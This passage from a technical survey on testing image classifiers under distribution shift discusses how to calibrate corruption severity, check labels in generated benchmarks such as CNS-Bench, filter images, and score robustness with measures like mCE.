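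On ImageNet photographs, only two of the six corruptions meet both targets at level 5. The patch, for example, can't meet both at any size. Windows away from the patch don't change and score 1, so the SSIM is roughly the share of the image that remains visible. When the patch covers 30% of the image, the SSIM is 0.67 and the PSNR is already 11.8 dB. Lowering the SSIM to 0.35 would require covering about two-thirds of the image, which would bring the PSNR down to around 8 dB.

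ImageNet-C also has no single standard of strength to match. Across the four ImageNet-C corruptions in the study, level 5 ranges from 12.2 dB for fog to 24.7 dB for JPEG compression.

Matching PSNR doesn't make corruptions equally hard for a classifier, as the study warns. The table gives the accuracy of one of the study's three classifiers. That classifier scored 70% on clean images.

| Corruption and level | PSNR | SSIM | Accuracy |
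|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, 5 | 24.7 dB | 0.71 | 24% |
| Patch, 1 | 24.6 dB | 0.97 | 65% |
| Fog, 2 | 13.5 dB | 0.58 | 52% |
| Gaussian noise, 5 | 13.4 dB | 0.17 | 5% |
| Patch, 5 | 11.8 dB | 0.67 | 47% |

SSIM explains some of the differences between corruptions with equal PSNR. Noise has a much lower SSIM than fog. But the strongest patch changes the image more than the strongest compression by both measures, and the classifier still does twice as well on the patched images. Compression damages every part of the object, while a patch may leave most of it untouched.

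### Matching corruptions by what people recognise

A tester can instead call two corruptions equally strong when people find them equally hard. Shen and colleagues' curves of human accuracy would allow this. Suppose people name 90% of objects correctly at one noise setting and at one blur setting. If a classifier scores 85% with that noise and 50% with that blur, its lower accuracy with blur is specific to the model. This scale also has a natural end point, the setting at which people can no longer name the object. Li and colleagues used this end point for some of LAION-C's strongest levels.

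Human calibration is expensive, and the result depends on how long people see each picture. Matching shifts by a classifier's errors is cheaper. Mintun and colleagues used an ordinary ResNet-50 to match ImageNet-C-bar to ImageNet-C this way. That suited their purpose, but tests matched on a ResNet-50's errors can't be used to compare which is harder for that model.

### Why level 3 has no fixed meaning

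Most test sets number their levels from 1 to 5, which can lead readers to make unjustified comparisons. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) sorts 59 corruptions from three collections by where they arise and what they look like. A corruption can arise in the environment, in the lens or sensor, in the camera's image processing, or during transfer. The source matters because corruptions that look alike can behave differently, and a model that handles one may fail on another. For example, poor focus, movement and smoothing software all blur an image, but the blur from poor focus depends on distance and the blur from movement has a direction.

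Becker and colleagues kept every collection's original levels and measured how strongly each one changed photographs from COCO, a standard object-detection dataset. The table shows the average PSNR. The last row comes from a collection for studying how people judge image quality, and the others come from code in the style of ImageNet-C.

| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
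|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 28.1 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 25.5 | 24.4 |
| Frost | 12.4 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 10.3 | 9.8 |
| Elastic distortion | 14.4 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.2 |
| Gaussian blur | 27.5 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 21.9 | 20.8 |
| Gaussian blur (image-quality collection) | 50.0 | 35.6 | 27.4 | 24.2 | 21.3 |

The two versions of Gaussian blur are nearly equally strong at their highest level. But level 1 of the image-quality version has no measurable effect (it measures 50 dB, the value for an unchanged image), and its level 3 is about as strong as the other version's level 1. Even within the ImageNet-C code, the mildest frost changes an image far more than the strongest JPEG compression does.

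Elastic distortion doesn't even get steadily stronger. Measured with PSNR, its first two levels change the image more than the last three. PSNR exaggerates the effect of moving things, as the shifted white square showed, but level 2 also changes the image most and level 3 least when measured with LPIPS, which compares the features of a trained network.

Becker and colleagues then ran object detectors on the corrupted photographs. At the same nominal level, the ImageNet-C corruptions generally did more damage than those from the image-quality collection. The paper attributes this to purpose, since ImageNet-C was designed to break models and the image-quality collection was designed to produce visible steps in quality. This is reasonable, but faults in the code may also contribute. Five of the 24 image-quality corruptions left the images unchanged at every level, and the mildest JPEG setting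 measured 4.9 dB, an average change of more than half the brightness range, which ordinary compression can't produce. Measuring each level is worthwhile if only to catch such mistakes.

### Stronger settings that are easier

A stronger setting can also be easier for a model. Saxena and colleagues found that, in vision-language models, mild glass blur reduced accuracy more than a severe loss of brightness. This mainly shows that nobody had matched the levels of the two corruptions. The results within glass blur are more surprising, because the models did better as the level rose. On the MMBench questions, the Qwen models lost an average of 7.0, 5.6 and 4.1 points at the low, middle and high levels, and the InternVL models lost 9.8, 8.3 and 7.1. The Gemma and Molmo models also lost less at the high level than at the low one.

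Glass blur shuffles neighbouring pixels and smooths the image, and the only setting that Saxena and colleagues list as increasing is the width of the smoothing. One possible explanation is that a wider blur hides the jagged edges left by the shuffling. If so, the level measures the smoothing, while the shuffling causes most of the errors.

Solarising, which inverts every pixel value above a threshold, is also hard at its mildest level. That level lowered scores by 5.6 points, perhaps because solarising turns white areas black. By contrast, even the strongest JPEG compression lowered the Qwen and InternVL models' scores by less than one point.

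Saxena and colleagues checked every combination of model and corruption for reversals, where accuracy drops less at a higher level than at the level below. They found at least one reversal in 30% of the combinations on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. If the levels had no effect, the drops at the three levels would come in random order and about 83% of combinations would have a reversal, so a higher level does usually mean a harder image.

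Many of the reversals are probably noise, especially on MMMU-Pro, where the images matter less. Saxena and colleagues argue that the reversals reflect the models' true behaviour because each run uses fixed random seeds, but fixed seeds only make the result repeatable. The samples contained 869 and 532 questions, and on MMBench about 80% of the drops at the low level were no larger than one point, or about nine questions. Another sample of questions could easily reverse the order of two such small drops. The pattern for glass blur is too consistent across models to dismiss as noise.

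### A slider for generated images

Generated snow has no built-in strength setting like the width of a blur. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) added one to Stable Diffusion in *CNS-Bench*. Rewriting the prompt wouldn't have worked, because a new prompt can change the whole picture, including the object. They also tried interpolating between the numerical representations of two captions. This worked for some classes, but for others it produced unrealistic images or a shift that didn't grow steadily.

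The solution uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), an efficient way to modify a large network. The original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only a small adapter that adds to them. Each addition is the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrix, an adapter made from a 1,000-by-4 and a 4-by-1,000 matrix has 8,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million.

Let $c$ be the plain caption for a class, such as a panda, and let $c_+$ be the caption for a panda in heavy snow. Training adjusts the adapter so that the modified model, given only the plain caption, follows the distribution

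$$p_{\theta^*}(x \mid c) \propto p_\theta(x \mid c)\; p_\theta(x \mid c_+)^{w}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $w$ is a fixed number. The model then favours images that fit both captions. To control the strength, the tester multiplies the adapter by a scale $s$ before adding it:

$$\theta^* = \theta + s\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

At $s = 0$ the model is the original Stable Diffusion. Raising $s$ adds more snow, but the pictures all show the same panda because they start from the same random noise.

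Switching the adapter on late helps to keep the panda the same. A diffusion model settles the layout of a picture in its early steps and fills in the appearance later. Dünkel and colleagues generate each image in 100 steps, with the adapter off for the first 25 and on for the remaining 75, so the object's shape and position are mostly fixed before the snow begins to affect the image. A sketch made this way also keeps the layout of the original picture, so it is probably a milder shift than a real pencil sketch, which often simplifies or exaggerates an object's shape.

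The benchmark covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts:

- **Styles:** cartoon, plush toy, pencil sketch, painting, sculpture, graffiti, video game and tattoo
- **Weather and air:** heavy snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm

Each pairing of class and shift has its own adapter. Training all 1,400 adapters took about 2,000 GPU hours. Each adapter generated images from 50 starting points at each of six scales from 0 to 2.5, for a total of 420,000 images. An automatic filter then removed images that no longer seemed to show the right class, leaving 192,168, with the same number at every scale.

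Like the levels of a corruption, the scale $s$ is a setting that needs checking. Dünkel and colleagues used CLIP to measure how well each image matched the shift, and found that raising $s$ by 0.5 improved the match in 73% of cases. People judged the shift clearly identifiable in 24% of the images at a scale of 1, 49% at 1.5, 76% at 2 and 84% at 2.5.

Higher scales give stronger shifts on average, but not for every image. The same scale may also give shifts of different strengths for snow and cartoons, or for snow on two different classes, because each adapter was trained separately. At a scale of 1, most images had no clearly visible shift, so high accuracy at that scale is little evidence of robustness.

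### Failure points

A series of pictures of the same object makes it possible to find where a classifier first goes wrong. If $x(s)$ is the version of an image at scale $s$ and $c$ is its correct class, the failure point is

$$s^* = \min\{s : f(x(s)) \neq c\}$$

The failure points of many images form a distribution. Suppose a tester runs a classifier on ten series at scales of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The classifier first errs on one series at 1, on three at 1.5 and on two at 2.5, and it classifies the other four correctly at every scale. A histogram of the failure points has bars of height 1, 3 and 2 at those scales. By a scale of 1.5, the classifier has failed on 40% of the series.

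This 40% is the share of series with at least one error so far. It can exceed the error rate at the next scale, because a classifier may be wrong at 1.5 and right again at 2. Such recoveries are likely when a higher $s$ doesn't always mean a stronger shift.

The four series without an error have failure points above 2.5, or none at all. Leaving such series out of the average can reverse a comparison between classifiers. A classifier that fails on only one of ten series, at a scale of 0.5, would have an average failure point of 0.5. One that fails on all ten at a scale of 2 would have an average of 2 and look better. The histogram should therefore come with the share of images on which the classifier never failed.

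Dünkel and colleagues found that failures built up gradually under snow, while most failures under the cartoon style came at a scale of about 1.5. They suggest that classifiers may switch to "comic book", one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. If so, the abrupt failure is partly due to labelling, since "comic book" is a defensible description of a cartoon panda. Under the painting style, the transformer DeiT3 failed gradually and ConvNeXt failed sharply at 1.5, although both average 79% accuracy at the strongest scale across all 14 shifts.

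### How more than 40 classifiers did

Dünkel and colleagues ran more than 40 classifiers on these images. Their main score, the relative corruption error, adds up the errors that a shift causes beyond those on the unshifted images, and divides by the same sum for AlexNet:

$$\text{rCE} = \frac{\sum_s (E_s - E_0)}{\sum_s (E_s^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_0^{\text{AlexNet}})}$$

$E_s$ is the error rate at scale $s$, and lower scores are better. The table compares five networks trained on the same labelled ImageNet photographs. VMamba is a state-space model, which reads an image as a sequence of patches and carries a running summary from one patch to the next. The last column compares all errors, including those on unshifted images, with AlexNet's.

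| Model | Type | Accuracy at $s=0$ | Accuracy at $s=2.5$ | rCE | All errors relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | Convolutional | 89% | 73% | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| ConvNeXt | Newer convolutional | 93% | 79% | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| ViT | Transformer | 87% | 69% | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| DeiT3 | Transformer, newer training | 91% | 79% | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| VMamba | State-space | 91% | 80% | 0.57 | 0.37 |

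Dünkel and colleagues have thin evidence for their general conclusion that state-space models are more robust than transformers and convolutional networks. VMamba is the only state-space model they tested, and it leads DeiT3 by about a point at the strongest scale. ConvNeXt makes the fewest errors overall, and it also moved ahead of DeiT3 when they corrected for accuracy on unshifted images. The gap between ViT and DeiT3 is much larger than any of these differences. Both are transformers of about the same size, so the training method seems to matter more here than the type of network.

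Larger models did better, up to a point. In the DeiT3 family, the score fell from 0.75 for the smallest model to 0.57 for the second largest, and the largest scored 0.58. Dünkel and colleagues found that this gain came from the larger models' better accuracy on unshifted images.

To study pretraining, Dünkel and colleagues compared versions of a single transformer design, using a score that is lower for more robust models. Training only on labelled ImageNet photographs gave a score of 0.93, and first training on ImageNet-21k, a much larger labelled collection, gave 0.72. Three other versions first learned from ordinary ImageNet photographs without labels. DINO scored 0.64, MoCo v3 scored 0.67, and MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches, scored 0.73. Dünkel and colleagues say that learning without labels improves robustness more than extra labelled data does. That is true of DINO and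 MoCo v3, but MAE did no better than the version first trained on ImageNet-21k.

Two versions of CLIP had the lowest scores, about 0.23, and the larger one lost only 5 points between the unshifted images and the strongest scale. But the filter probably removed some images that CLIP would have misclassified, because it relied partly on CLIP's own measure of whether an image still showed the object. CLIP was also trained on web data, so drawings and snow scenes weren't new to it.

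Dünkel and colleagues also tested a classifier built from a diffusion model, which picks the label that best helps the model predict the noise in an image. On a smaller set of snow and cartoon images, its accuracy fell by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 7 for an ordinary ViT and 5 for MAE.

The rankings also changed with the type of shift and its strength. Under the painting style, ViT did better than the other architectures at a low scale but worse at high ones, while under the cartoon style the order stayed the same at every scale. Dünkel and colleagues treated two models as tied when their accuracies, each with a margin of one standard error, overlapped. This standard is lenient, because two equally good models tested on separate samples would be ranked differently about 16% of the time. All the models were tested on the same images, which makes chance differences smaller, so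 the larger reversals, which would not have shown up in a test at a single strength, are probably real.

### Shrinking the overlap with the training data

The scale $s$ doesn't depend on a classifier's training data, so the same setting can be a large shift for one model and a small one for another. Friedman and Chowers tied strength to the training data by generating both the training and test images with a diffusion model that always turns the same starting point into the same image. They assumed that different starting points give different images. Training on images from one region of starting points and testing on images from another then controls how much the two sets overlap.

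The experiments used three kinds of shift, each with images like CIFAR-10's and with small images of ten ImageNet classes. In the overlap shift, the starting points for generating training images come from half of a sphere, and those for test images come from another half, centred at some angle from the first. In the extend shift, the test region grows beyond the half used for training. The truncation shift moves the starting points further from the centre of the space.

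For the overlap shift, the training and test regions are half-spheres. When their centres are $\theta$ degrees apart, they share a fraction $1 - \theta/180$ of their area, so the intensity $\mathcal{I}$ from the start of the report is $\theta/180$. At 90 degrees, half of the test region lies outside the training region.

In practice, the training and test images probably separate much sooner. To place a point in the half-sphere, Friedman and Chowers take a random point and move it halfway toward the centre of that half. The space for CIFAR-10 has so many dimensions (3,072) that nearly every random point is almost at a right angle to the centre, so the halfway points lie in a thin ring about 45 degrees from it. Moving the centre by only 20 degrees moves the ring by several times its own thickness. The formula gives this shift an intensity of 0.11, but hardly any test points fall where training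 points were common. The angle can still be used to set the strength of a shift, but it understates how unfamiliar the test images are.

All the classifiers lost accuracy as the shift grew, even though the images still looked much like the originals. The truncation shift seemed to reduce accuracy the most.

A small ResNet trained on twice as many images from the same region lost accuracy at essentially the same rate. When Friedman and Chowers drew its training images from the whole space of starting points, its accuracy no longer fell. They conclude that the range of the training images matters, not their number alone. The experiment supports this for datasets of CIFAR-10's size, but it doesn't show that the second network could handle unfamiliar images, because its training had covered the test region.

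Augmentation helped every model that Friedman and Chowers tried it on. With RandAugment, the classifiers' accuracy started higher and fell more slowly, but it still dropped by around 10% on the shifted images. Friedman and Chowers suggest that random edits widen the range of training images and so make the effective shift smaller. The ResNet was more robust than a vision transformer and two other architectures, although transformers usually need more than the 50,000 training images used here.

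Accuracy loss across the CIFAR-10 versions grew roughly in proportion to the average distance between a test image and its nearest training image. Friedman and Chowers use the slope of this line as a measure of robustness, where a slope of zero means the classifier loses no accuracy. A tester could use the line to estimate the loss at an untested strength if the images come from the same generator and the same kind of shift. For other shifts, the estimate could be badly wrong because distance alone is a poor guide to how hard an image is to classify.

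## Checking that the label survives and the image is fair

A stronger shift is more likely to hide the object or turn it into something else. The classifier then can't give the expected answer, and the tester is responsible for the error. Dünkel and colleagues measured how often this happens with their snow and cartoon shifts. They started from 2,966 generated pictures, raised the scale of the shift in steps, and counted how many pictures still clearly showed the right object.

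| Scale of the shift | Pictures that still showed the object | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,966 | |
| 0.5 | 2,955 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 2,906 | 2% |
| 1.5 | 2,740 | 8% |
| 2 | 2,498 | 16% |
| 2.5 | 2,110 | 29% |

The lost pictures include some in which people could still see a few of the object's features. Even so, if the tester kept every picture, a classifier that always agreed with people could score as little as 71% at the strongest scale. Its accuracy would fall steadily as the shift grew, so it could be mistaken for a classifier with poor robustness.

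### Small changes that alter the label

Even a small change can alter the correct label. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) argue that neural networks are too sensitive to changes that don't matter and also ignore many changes that do. Ordinary adversarial examples exploit the sensitivity, while invariance-based ones change the object without changing the network's answer.

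Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define this precisely. Let $\mathcal{O}(x)$ be the label that people would give to image $x$. For an image that the classifier $f$ gets right, an invariance-based example is a new image $x^*$ with

$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad \mathcal{O}(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x), \qquad \|x^* - x\| \le \varepsilon$$

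People must also be able to give $x^*$ a label, so a picture of nothing doesn't count.

To make such images from MNIST digits, Tramèr and colleagues looked for the most similar training image of a different digit, after small rotations and shifts to line the two up. They then changed the original toward that image as far as the limit allowed. In one case, altering 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. They also made some images by hand. They counted a label as changed if more than 70% of the people who labelled the image agreed on a new digit.

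| Largest change to any pixel (scale of 0 to 1) | Changed label, automatic method | Changed label, made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They tested the images with a limit of 0.4 on a classifier that was mathematically proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of the MNIST test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The classifier agreed with people on only 60% of the automatic images and 12% of the handmade ones. Since 63% of the automatic images and 12% of the handmade ones had kept their original label, a classifier that always gave the original label would have scored about the same.

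A tester who copied the labels from the original images would have marked this classifier right almost every time. A better classifier that recognised the new digits would have scored lower. Label changes can therefore make a classifier look either more or less robust than it is.

Training for robustness can make the problem worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to resist small perturbations were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than ordinary classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues found the same even for classifiers trained with perturbation limits below 0.1.

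These experiments used MNIST because no one could yet train a strongly robust classifier for ImageNet. A photograph's correct label can also change at a small distance. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple by moving the image a straight-line distance of 19. An 8/255 attack can't move an image quite that far. Strong noise moves it several times further, but often leaves the object recognisable.

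A simple distance between images can't establish whether a shift preserved the label. If every image were closer, under some distance, to all images with its own label than to any image with another label, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every image perfectly, by choosing the nearest example. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the recognition problem. PSNR and SSIM can measure the strength of a shift, but they can't replace checking the label.

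### Asking people

The most direct check is to show the images to people. Dünkel and colleagues recruited 14 graduate students and had two of them label each image as "class", "partly class" or "not class". "Partly class" covered cases such as a ladybird without its spots. One vote for "not class" was enough to reject an image.

The students judged only about 2,700 difficult images. Dünkel and colleagues accepted the other 15,000 or so automatically, because DINOv2 and at least one of three ImageNet classifiers had labelled them correctly and CLIP had scored them as a good match for the class name. This saved a lot of work, but a classifier can label an image correctly because of its background, so a few of the accepted images may not show the object.

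The students also had an advantage over a classifier because they knew the class name in advance and often saw several versions of the same picture, with more or less snow. Someone who has just seen a sea lion on a beach can probably find it again under a snowdrift. The human check for ImageNet-D similarly asked whether a named object was recognisable. A stricter test is to show each image once and ask people to pick the class from a list, as Shen and colleagues did. This is closer to the classifier's task, but it is hard with 1,000 ImageNet classes because few people know the names of ImageNet's 118 dog breeds.

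### What an automatic filter throws away

Dünkel and colleagues couldn't show people all 420,000 of their generated images, so they used the labelled ones to develop an automatic filter. A common method is to discard images that CLIP matches poorly with a caption naming the class. They combined four comparisons:

1. The image with a caption naming the class, using CLIP.
2. The image with a caption naming both the class and the shift, using CLIP.
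3. The image with its unshifted version, using CLIP's image features.
4. The image with its unshifted version, using DINOv2's features.

Each comparison's threshold was strict enough to catch more than 90% of the wrong-class images. A threshold that strict also rejects many valid images, so the filter discarded an image only if at least two comparisons rejected it. This keeps more of the valid images when the comparisons reject different ones.

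| Filter | Wrong-class images removed | Valid images removed |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP and caption only | 90% | 36% |
| Combined | 88% | 12% |

The second column matters because the valid images that a filter removes are likely to be the hard ones. Suppose a tester has 1,000 images at a strong setting, and 290 no longer show the object, about the share that Dünkel and colleagues lost at their strongest scale. A classifier gets 497 (70%) of the 710 valid images right and all 290 invalid ones wrong. Suppose also that it misclassifies two-thirds of the valid images that each filter removes.

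| Filter | Valid images left | Invalid images left | Right answers | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 710 | 290 | 497 | 50% |
| CLIP and caption only | 454 | 29 | 412 | 85% |
| Combined | 625 | 35 | 469 | 71% |
| Perfect | 710 | 0 | 497 | 70% |

With the CLIP filter, the classifier seems to make half as many errors as it really does. The combined filter gives a figure close to the true one, partly because its mistakes happen to offset each other. It removes some hard images, which raises the measured accuracy, and leaves in some invalid ones, which lowers it. If the CLIP filter had removed valid images at random, the measured accuracy would have been 66%, so most of the distortion comes from which images it removes.

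Dünkel and colleagues saw the same pattern when they tested a ResNet-50. Its accuracy fell far too much without a filter and too little with the CLIP filter. With the combined filter, it fell about as much as it did on the images that people had checked.

The combined filter may still be biased against severe shifts. Two of its four comparisons measure how much an image has changed from its unshifted version, so pictures that change a lot but remain recognisable are at particular risk of being wrongly removed. The labelled images also covered only snow and cartoons, so the filter may work less well for tattoos or sculptures.

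Dünkel and colleagues kept a series of six pictures only if all six passed, which left 32,028 of 70,000 series. This keeps the objects the same at every scale, so differences between scales don't come from differences between objects. But the benchmark leaves out every object that disappears at the strongest scale, even at scales where it was still visible.

As a final check, they had people examine 300 images from the filtered benchmark, and three showed the wrong class. An error rate of 1% is reassuring, although with so few images the true rate could be almost 3%. The sample also mixed all six scales. If all three errors came from the strongest scale, which would account for about 50 of the images, the rate there would be 6%. Reporting the results for each scale would show whether this is a problem.

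### Checking for remaining signal

A tester can also train a model on the shifted images and check whether its accuracy on new ones is above chance, as Li and colleagues did by fine-tuning a model on LAION-C's distortions. If it isn't, the images probably contain too little information for a fair test.

Success on the signal check is harder to interpret than failure, because the model may be using the background or may have learned the generator's mistakes. The tester can check for reliance on the background by repeating the experiment with the object masked out. Learned mistakes are a separate problem. If a generator always turned sea lions into seals, a model trained on those pictures would learn to label seals as sea lions. The signal check can therefore identify images that are impossible to classify, but people still have to confirm the labels of the rest.

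### Where to stop

Researchers disagree about how much corruption is too much. Many studies report results for ImageNet-C's fifth level, but *SwordBench*, a 2026 study of ways to edit a vision model's internal representations, omits that level because the corruption often hides the object. Its example pictures show fog, frost and Gaussian noise, and heavy noise can clearly hide an object.

Dropping the fifth level as a general rule, though, discards too much. DINOv3's average error is at most 19.6% over all five levels and 11.6% on clean photographs. If corruption never makes the images easier on average, its error at the fifth level can't exceed $5 \times 19.6 - 4 \times 11.6 \approx 52\%$. DINOv3 therefore classifies at least 48% of those images correctly from among 1,000 labels, so many of them must still contain a good deal of information about the object.

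Excluding a whole severity level is crude because it removes readable JPEG images along with unreadable noisy ones. It would be better to set a separate limit for each corruption, at the strongest setting where people can still name most of the objects. If people's answers are available for individual images, the tester can also keep readable images beyond that limit.

### The generator's own shift

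An image can have the right label and still be an unfair test of snow, because generated pictures differ from photographs even without snow. Dünkel and colleagues generated ordinary images of 100 ImageNet classes, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified 68% of them correctly. After textual inversion, which teaches the generator what each class looks like in ImageNet, accuracy rose to 74%, and the FID between generated and real images fell from 33.8 to 27.1.

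ResNet-50 scores about 80% on real ImageNet photographs. If it scored 74% on generated images without snow and 60% on generated snow scenes, the generator would account for 6 of the 20 points lost and the snow for 14. Comparing shifted images with unshifted ones from the same generator removes the generator's share. Vendrow and colleagues' test with plates makes this comparison, as does Dünkel and colleagues' relative corruption error.

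This comparison removes only the differences that both sets share. If the generator draws dogs well but draws snow-covered dogs badly, the bad drawing still counts as an effect of snow. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that asking for snow may change other things too, because the generator has learned associations from its training data.

The generator's shift can also make images easier. On the unshifted images in the final benchmark, a ResNet-50 scored 91%, well above its accuracy on real photographs. The filter and the choice of classes probably explain much of this, but the result shows that a high score on generated images can be misleading too.

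### Newer generators produce narrower images

In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) found a reason to be cautious about assuming that newer generators make better test images because their pictures look more realistic. Their main experiment, however, was about training. They used 13 open text-to-image models to generate 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, with only the class name as a prompt. They trained a new ResNet-50 on each model's images and tested it on real photographs and on more images from the same generator.

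| Source of the training images | Year | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on the generator's own images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | | 73.0% | |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

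The decline isn't perfectly steady, but the newest generator in the table was by far the worst source of training data. To find out why, Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured density and coverage. Density is high when many generated images are close to real ones, and coverage is the share of real images with at least one generated image nearby. If a hundred generated dogs all resembled the same one of ten real dogs, density would be high but coverage only 10%. Many of the generators that did badly had high density and low coverage, and their images showed a clearly visible object in the centre against a plain or blurred background.

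The reverse experiment is more relevant to testing. A classifier trained on real photographs labelled the generated images, and its accuracy rose as the generators became newer. A test made with a recent generator and short prompts may therefore contain few awkward angles or cluttered scenes, and a high score on it would be weak evidence of robustness.

A narrow set of images can still be useful for measuring the effect of snow, because the tester compares each object with and without it. But the result may apply only to large, centred objects. Detailed captions written from real photographs made the output more varied. Lowering the guidance scale, which controls how strictly the generator follows its prompt, should also increase variety. Adamkiewicz and colleagues set it to 2 to balance quality and variety, while Dünkel and colleagues used 7.5, which may have made their images less varied.

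Generated images also lose fine texture. Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed real photographs through the part of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that compresses and rebuilds images, without generating anything new, and trained classifiers on the results. Accuracy on real photographs fell only from 73.0% to 70.5%, but it fell from 51.6% to 37.6% when the classifiers could use only fine detail. As a control, a tester could run real test photographs through the same step and measure how much accuracy an existing classifier loses.

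### Judging whether weather looks real

An unrealistic image, such as one of LAION-C's mosaics, can be a good test. Realism matters when the tester wants to draw conclusions about real fog or snow.

*Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of adding fog, rain, snow and darkness to 40 photographs taken from a car on clear days. Three vision-language models judged each edit against the original photograph, accepting it only if the new conditions looked convincing and the rest of the scene was unchanged.

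Ruck and colleagues also measured how close the edited images came to real ones. For each condition $k$, they computed the mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$ of the CLIP features of real photographs. An edited image with features $x$ is then at a distance

$$d_k(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1} (x-\mu_k)}$$

They subtracted from this the same distance computed for all the bad-weather and night photographs together, to cancel out features that all road scenes share. Lower values mean a closer match to the intended condition.

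| Editing method | Accepted by the judges | Distance from real images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Image Edit Plus | 94.8% | 53.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.2% | 57.8 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 85.8% | 46.5 |
| Flux Kontext | 62.6% | 99.9 |
| imgaug (fixed rules) | 26.3% | 201.5 |

The generative editors scored better on both measures than imgaug, a library that applies simple rules such as adding noise or lowering contrast. Fog was the exception, where the judges accepted 62% of imgaug's images. Flux did badly mainly on night images, which it made so dark that their contents disappeared.

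The reasons for rejection matter more to a tester than the overall scores. Of the judges' rejections of imgaug's images, 97.5% were only because the weather looked fake. With GPT-Image-1 and Qwen, most rejections were only because the scene had changed. Given each editor's rejection rate, this happened in about 10% of all judgements for GPT-Image-1 and 3% for Qwen. If an editor removes a pedestrian while adding rain, a model that correctly reports no pedestrian will be marked wrong, so the label needs checking even when the weather looks convincing.

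The acceptance rates are better for ranking editors than for deciding whether an image could pass for real. The judges agreed only moderately, and Ruck and colleagues didn't check the judges' answers against people's. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 99.4% of real bad-weather and night photographs but only 43.8% of the edited images, while the other two judges each accepted more than 70% of them. Gemini may have noticed flaws that the others missed. The three judges together accepted 93.3% of real rain photographs and the same share of Qwen's edits, but this doesn't make the two equally realistic, because real rain can be too light to see and an editor may get a high score by exaggerating it.

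### Generated weather and real weather

Dünkel and colleagues compared their generated weather images with OOD-CV, a set of real photographs that includes objects in snow, rain and fog. They trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's own training images, which cover ten kinds of object, and tested it on both the generated and the real images.

Accuracy on the real weather photographs was 70.3% in snow, 66.2% in rain and 62.5% in fog. On the generated images, it stayed around 95% up to a scale of 1.5, began to fall at 2, and was still above the real-weather scores at 3, the highest scale. Fog lowered accuracy the most on the generated images and also had the lowest score among the real photographs, but only 24 of the real photographs showed fog, so that agreement could easily be chance.

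Dünkel and colleagues suggest that the real photographs are harder for reasons other than weather. Some are small or noisy, and in some the object is partly hidden or cut off by the edge of the picture. Their examples support this, which favours using generated images, because a generator can change the weather and leave most other things alone. But the gap could also mean that the generated weather is too mild, or that generated objects are unusually easy to recognise, as Adamkiewicz and colleagues' results would suggest.

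To help separate these explanations, the tester could measure how much accuracy falls from clear to snowy photographs in the real set and from unshifted to snowy images in the generated set. If the real photographs are hard mainly because of their quality, the classifier should do badly on the clear ones too, and the two drops should be similar. If the clear and snowy photographs are otherwise alike, a much larger drop in the real set would suggest that the generated snow is too mild.

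## Scoring a classifier and judging what the score predicts

Once the images have passed these checks, the tester runs a classifier on them and counts its mistakes. The tester can compute several scores from these counts, but some scores hide the failures that a test of severe shift should reveal. It is also uncertain how well a score on altered images predicts accuracy on unaltered photographs.

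### Four scores

Let $A_0$ be a classifier's accuracy on the original images and $A_s$ its accuracy at severity level $s$. The simplest score is the average accuracy over the levels:

$$\bar A = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} A_s$$

The drop from clean accuracy, $A_0 - \bar A$, measures the shift's effect on the classifier. A small drop isn't always good, because a classifier that guesses at random is equally inaccurate with or without the shift.

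In mean corruption error (mCE), the usual score for ImageNet-C, the baseline is AlexNet. With $E_{s,c}$ for the error rate on corruption $c$ at level $s$, Hendrycks and Dietterich define

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \text{CE}_c$$

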